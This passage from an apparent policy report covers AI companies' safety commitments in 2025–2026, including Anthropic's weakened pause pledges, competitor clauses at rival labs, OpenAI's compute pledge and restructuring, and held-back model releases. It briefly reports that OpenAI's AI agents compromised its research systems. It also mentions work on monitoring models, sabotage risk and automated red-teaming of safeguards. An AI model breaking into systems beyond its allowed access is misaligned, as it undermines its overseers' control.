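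OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broke the trust its work depends on. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside safety organisation. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe the information or the further misconduct. It also said it strongly supported the steps the researchers were calling for on open discussion and outside auditing.

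The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and believed those warnings were the real reason.

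Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Wang told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged it to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

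Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the investigation's evidence. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because of who they were. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish the details, but the researchers cannot answer an unspecified charge. They infer OpenAI's motive from the timing and their roles. Korbak had earlier written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests that the company had tolerated open criticism until then.

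Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but it was narrower than METR had wanted. Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, so an employee who wants to report a broken promise to Apollo cannot count on keeping the conversation from OpenAI. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

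## Promises to pause, and why four companies weakened them

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required protections are not ready. It is the most expensive promise in a safety framework, because the company must stop while its rivals continue. Inspectors and employees can report a breach only while the commitment is in force. Anthropic made the best-known one in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also had wording that let them consider other companies' conduct.

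### The 2023 commitment

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required one set of protections before Anthropic trained or stored a model and another before anyone used it. Anthropic committed to pause training, delay release, or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the rules for that level. It called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

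A pause would have come about in these steps:

1. Anthropic would test each model for warning signs whenever its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods.
2. It would aim to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. A model that showed no warning signs at one test could then be at most four times larger at the next, and still short of the danger.
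3. If a test triggered before the next level's protections were ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If it had been, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

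Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, because a company that depends on revenue from its next model to cover its current costs cannot easily pause.

The policy's one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening" of its rules if AI would help in defence, though it would consult governments first and publish its case as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that the danger of other companies' models did not make it "acceptable" for its own to be dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

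Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still lists where the company fell short in the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But it responded to the late tests by extending the testing interval from three months to six, and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

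### A broader exception in 2024

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A footnote to the rules on changing the policy made that commitment conditional. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed "a serious risk for the world", Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

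The 2024 clause dropped the 2023 exception's requirement of a bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, and required only a careless competitor. With it, Anthropic accepted the argument it had rejected in the earlier footnote. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many people still thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

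The second version also gave Anthropic ways to avoid a pause. If it could not put its ASL-3 protections in place immediately, it could use temporary substitutes, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would still pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was ready.

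Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025, just before Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections. In March it formally dropped the promise to define each safety level in advance, which Obsolete soon accused it of abandoning. In May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, so nobody can say how much the old standard would have constrained the company. The May version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

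### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole document in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on February 24.

| Subject | Before | From February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, subject to the competitor clause | A duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
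| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Anthropic expected to require it at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which was replacing an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
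| Reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it released a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Plans for the next set of safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept several other duties without conditions. It still has an officer responsible for the policy, a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and its earlier promises to staff who report breaches or raise safety concerns.

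The industry recommendations are much more demanding than Anthropic's own plans. Under them, for example, once AI can greatly accelerate research, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a major state nor a malicious insider, up to and including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will campaign for the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

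Risk Reports must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and they cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra danger. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. Outside review is compulsory only if both the model is "highly capable", meaning it passes the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version of the report.

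Anthropic's policy still includes a duty to pause, in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it can do the same. Neither rule covers a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, which is when a pause commitment would matter most. For example, if Anthropic and two rivals were all about to build highly capable models and one rival was careless, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe.

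Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that this was "any kind of U-turn", in an interview quoted by Futurism. He was partly right, because the old commitment had depended on rivals since 2024. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic reversed the default. It used to start from strong protections and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. When Anthropic doesn't know what rivals are doing, which it expects to be common, the old rules required it to hold back and the new ones let it continue.

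### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following months, not always in the same direction. In early April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix did not require it. It called this a clarification, and the wording creates no duty. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which tightened the policy.

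Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest as of July, narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports inside the company. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received them. Now they have to reach at least 200 employees, and the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. But in February it had presented wide circulation as a safeguard, since staff who saw the full report could object if the public version hid too much.

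Three of the four revisions also changed a threshold. In July, Anthropic settled on a threshold for automated research that is crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the reason that the rate of progress has doubled. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power for training grows threefold in a year and training methods also improve threefold, effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

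Anthropic also said that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not cross this second threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because whatever is holding progress back may continue to do so. This is defensible for a measure meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could hand much of its research to AI and stay below the threshold because a chip shortage kept progress from accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate uses a different baseline, but it suggests that the exact definition may soon matter.

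### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite in an announcement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, added the last of the reasons below, which Williams and Freund summarise.

1. The danger to the public depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The company that paused falls behind, and can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier or influence policy.
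4. One company may be unable to provide the protections that later models will need. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, which described the highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.
5. Governments have not filled the gap, because the political climate has turned against regulation.
6. The thresholds are hard to read. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests cannot show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish.
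7. A threshold that triggers costly protections or a pause gives the company a reason not to declare that it has crossed it, which misleads everyone else about the danger.

Anthropic concluded that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, and that it should promise only what it could deliver whatever others did. The first three reasons are versions of the problem in the two-company game, where neither company gains by holding back alone.

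One weakness of this argument is that, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own document, the situation in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". The 2024 competitor clause already covered that situation, so the argument supports having an exception, which Anthropic had, better than it supports abandoning the rule. Williams and Freund answer that a company relying on the clause would be tempted to claim that its models added little risk when they added a lot. Anthropic faces the same temptation under version 3.0 because a Risk Report may rest on that claim, though the board and the trust must now approve it and the public can read the reasoning.

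Critics and defenders also disagree about what a company would achieve by pausing alone. Anthropic thinks it would mainly lose ground. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act together. They doubt that publishing a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway would have the same effect. There is little evidence to settle this. In 2022, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held back an early model, and OpenAI released ChatGPT months later. That counts against the idea that rivals follow a good example, but hardly anyone knew about Anthropic's decision at the time.

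In the seventh reason, Karnofsky admitted that strict consequences could bias Anthropic's own judgement of whether it had crossed a threshold. Lighter consequences weaken the motive to overlook a crossing. But the same reasoning favours thresholds with no consequences at all, and then it would hardly matter whether the company reported them honestly. Having an outsider decide whether a threshold had been crossed would address the motive and keep the consequences. Version 3.0 does this only in part, because its outside reviewers comment after Anthropic has decided.

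### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted badly to the rewrite but then became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept its commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

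They give nearly as much space to their worries as to their praise. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that rivals may weaken their own pledges without publishing similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argue that if the problem really is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation. They were less alarmed than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. That expectation was reasonable, but it means their approval of the change rests partly on a low opinion of the original pledge.

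They expected the result to depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy. Anthropic has reported progress on its Roadmap. By April 2 it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security, which was an easy goal because it only required launching them. A harder goal was to build an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the rewards it had offered outsiders between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own progress in both cases. METR's published criticism of the Risk Reports is better evidence that the new arrangement exposes problems.

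### Did the Pentagon or the market force the change?

The argument that Pentagon pressure led Anthropic to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy rests on timing. Futurism noted that Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over the company's limits on military use. But the policy deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to Anthropic's separate Usage Policy, so weakening it did not give the Pentagon anything it was asking for. The dates also fit poorly, since Anthropic's archive shows that it had set the wording of the red-teaming goal in its new Roadmap by February 19, five days before the ultimatum.

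The evidence for commercial pressure is stronger. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to produce an "affirmative case", a document showing that it had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation when they were close to applying, although Anthropic softened the effect by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground, and it had promised similar reports for later models.

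This is consistent with a company avoiding a burden, but also with one that had found its rule unworkable. Falling behind would damage both Anthropic's revenue and its influence on safety, so asking which it feared for does not help to decide between these explanations. The less demanding promises that Anthropic did not make are better evidence. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither would have required it to stop while rivals continued. Anthropic instead made its safety goals non-binding, which suggests that it wanted flexibility as well as protection from careless rivals.

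### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The wider retreat began before Anthropic's rewrite, but its footnote of October 2024 came before similar wording at the other three companies.

When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it described some of the protections as recommendations for the industry as a whole, a year before Anthropic made the same distinction. It added that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer has them. One example is security against theft, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's.

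OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

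Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 built the comparison with rivals into its threshold. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. A model that only matched what a rival already offered would not meet that test, so Meta could continue developing it without invoking an exception. The evidence that Meta has retreated further since then is weaker than the evidence for the other companies, and comes mainly from one reviewer's comments for the AI Safety Index.

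| Company and date | What lets it lower or avoid protections | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent protections | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| Meta, February 2025 | The dangerous help is available elsewhere | Nothing, because the model does not reach the threshold |
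| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, admit the change, add no meaningful risk and stay ahead of the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No exception needed in most cases | Publish a Risk Report, with extra approval if it relies on rivals' risks |

OpenAI's clause is the best of these for the public. If every company followed it, each would have to remain safer than the most careless, which would limit how far protections could fall. They could still fall a long way, since a company need only be slightly safer than a very careless rival, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

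According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

### Pauses that companies took anyway

Two companies then slowed down voluntarily, but only briefly. OpenAI found on July 20, 2026 that its AI agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It moved its computing power to other work in the meantime, so the pause delayed its progress by less than two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its internal security again in August after early signs that its Astra model had serious hacking abilities.

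Anthropic said that no incident of its own had prompted it to act. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He also said it was moving more than 100 extra employees from building models to safety work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei spoke of "costly delays".

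Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially amid rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but it doesn't support the claim that investors will punish any restraint. The delay is also in some tension with Kaplan's remark in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training. Six weeks is far short of an open-ended pause, and Anthropic could choose the timing. Still, the delay has shown that a company can withstand some delay alone, which was less clear from Anthropic's argument for version 3.0.

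### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, twelve days before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

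Anthropic's shares began trading the day after the statement appeared. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, Nolan reports, and the speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety.

Tegmark chairs the institute whose index gave Anthropic the best grade of nine companies. This can be consistent with the statement, because the index compares companies with each other, while the statement judges Anthropic against a safety standard that the signatories think no company meets. They singled out Anthropic partly because it had promised more. Unfortunately, this gives other companies a reason not to make pause commitments, since a company that never made one can't be criticized for dropping it. On the other hand, a pledge that a company could abandon without consequences would be worth little, and Anthropic has lost some of its oldest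 supporters by abandoning this one.

### Slowing down together

Since the autumn of 2026, the companies have mostly proposed that everybody slow down at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but argued that the industry needed to slow down. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and testing, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast frontier models advance and how much AI is used to build its successors. One proposal would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

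Amodei defends staying at the frontier in the meantime by appealing to the race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that this means running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

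On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Shared limits would fix the weakness in every competitor clause, because no company would have to guess whether its rivals were holding back. But they would need a measure of ability that everyone accepts.

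OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives a one-in-ten chance to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. The measure takes little compute, and companies already calculate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan gave Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction. Companies could then technically comply with the agreement while their models kept becoming more dangerous.

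## Promises about money, company structure and disclosure, and launches that were held back

AI companies have also promised to spend money on safety, to limit what investors can earn, and to publish safety tests when they release a model. These promises should be easier to keep than a commitment to pause, because none of them requires a company to stop work. OpenAI and Google still fell short of some of them. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they could have sold, although no published rule clearly required it.

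### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to keep control of AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. This was a serious pledge, because AI companies are usually short of computing power and their researchers can do little without it.

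ChatGPT was then seven months old, and the teams building and running OpenAI's products wanted the same chips. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting a fifth. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed his broader charge that it had put products ahead of safety. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

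That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the company, not one team. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which introduced the team and promised the computing power to "this effort" in the same sentence. Safety work across a company can include filtering ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI had to do anyway to sell the product.

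OpenAI stated its promise as a number, but to check it, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and how much of it the safety work used. OpenAI published neither figure. It also set no schedule, and Fortune's sources said it was unclear whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end.

Small differences in wording also greatly changed the size of the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 50, 150, 450 and 1,350 units in the next four years. (These figures are invented, but AI companies' use of computing power has grown about this fast.) A fifth of the power secured "to date" is 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over the four years. That is 10% of the company's use in the first year and less than 0.4% in the fourth. In August 2024, Sam Altman described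 the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources", without mentioning a date. A fifth of everything OpenAI used over the four years would be 400 units, 20 times as much.

The company-wide reading also makes the promise easier to keep as models become more dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model for bad behaviour added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If monitoring counts as safety work, OpenAI could meet much of its target that way without doing any of the research it had promised.

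The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI abandoned its promise to the original team within a year, but nobody outside the company can prove it. An auditor could have checked the ratio once a year without publishing OpenAI's total.

### From capped returns to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment, put the nonprofit in control of it, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The caps would have little effect unless AI became as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected.

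Investors later wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the owners' profits. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control.

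OpenAI could not make this change without dealing with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Attorneys general oversee charities and can go to court if a charity transfers its assets for too little money. Both examined the plan, and former employees urged them to block it. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also suing OpenAI over its founding promises. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, saying it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

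Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. The main safety conditions come from Delaware's attorney general:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds.
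- The committee's chair may observe meetings of the company's board but not sit on it.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and staff and other investors received the rest.

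OpenAI abolished the caps, and whether the Foundation is better off depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion in total. Under the old terms the Foundation would get everything above that, and under the new ones it gets 26% of the whole. The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $676 billion. If OpenAI ends up worth $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $1.3 trillion, plus whatever its right to extra shares brings, compared with $4.5 trillion under the old terms. Any cap total near $500 billion gives the same pattern. The caps were meant for the case where OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, and that is the case in which it has given up the promise.

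OpenAI therefore kept the nonprofit's control and dropped the limit on profits. It said it made the change because it needed capital, which is believable given its spending on computing power. The nonprofit's control is weaker than the conditions suggest, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. A Foundation director who wanted to act on bad behavior by the company would usually have to remove a colleague or themselves. The three dismissed researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee in October 2026, and its response would show how independent it is.

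### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report on every significant new release covered by the commitments. OpenAI calls these reports system cards, and Google calls them model cards, a format its researchers helped invent in 2019.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The model immediately topped a popular public ranking, so it is hard to argue that it was too weak to be covered by Google's disclosure pledge. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and releasing models much faster than before. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told reporters that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and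 AI policy specialists complained that it contained little about safety. A longer technical report followed in June.

In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, some by outside testers.

The White House text set no date for publication, so Google could be late without clearly breaking its promise. But calling the model "experimental" did not change what it could do, and the public was already using it. A report published three weeks after release came too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day, or whether Google should release it.

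OpenAI made a similar exception a few weeks later, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card (TechCrunch, 2025). OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the company had told governments that system cards were "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that the commitments were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish.

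Google gained very little by publishing late. It most likely did so because a safety report needs the attention of the same people who are rushing to finish the model, and because Google faced no consequences for waiting. Public criticism seems to have had some effect, since Google published a report under its safety framework alongside Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

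### Anthropic restricts Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, and was most worried about its hacking ability. Anthropic had spent the previous weeks using Mythos to find thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. One of the flaws was 27 years old. Under what it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could repair their software first.

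No pledge required Anthropic to limit the release. The company wrote in the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Readers disagreed about whether this meant the policy had failed. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought it didn't, and that Anthropic had simply found a specific threat and limited the release to match. Both readings can be right. Anthropic behaved carefully, but its main safety policy would have let it sell the model to everyone, so the public was relying on the company's judgement.

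Anthropic may even have broken a smaller rule in the same policy. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, another forum post, argues that Anthropic missed the deadline for doing so, based partly on evidence about the companies that took part in the launch. If the argument is right, Anthropic made an expensive decision that the policy didn't require, but failed to publish on time a required document that would have cost little to produce.

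Anthropic's main cost was the sales it gave up by not offering its best model to all customers. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own product.

Anthropic had other reasons to hold back. A company whose model helped criminals break into hospitals or banks could be sued and would certainly be questioned by Congress. A limited release was also good publicity, and it put Anthropic's newest model inside several of the world's largest technology companies. A company short of chips might also have wanted to limit access, although Anthropic did not give this as a reason. Government pressure is a poor explanation for the original decision, since Anthropic made it in a setting that Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has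 cybersecurity experts rattled* described as "barely regulated at all", largely because the Trump administration wanted it that way.

Restricting the model also had drawbacks for the public. Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a private company now held ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software. Anyone who stole the model would get them too. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

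Anthropic said that before lifting the restriction, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and it planned to try them first on a less risky model. It later wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. It released its next model of this class as Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. Government pressure came later, when a US order suspended Fable 5.

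### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the kind of rule that Anthropic lacked for Mythos. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

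However, OpenAI first paused because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July, not because of this rule. The Critical threshold became relevant a few weeks later, with a different model, Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Began its two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
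| August 18 | Made the two-week pause public, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold |
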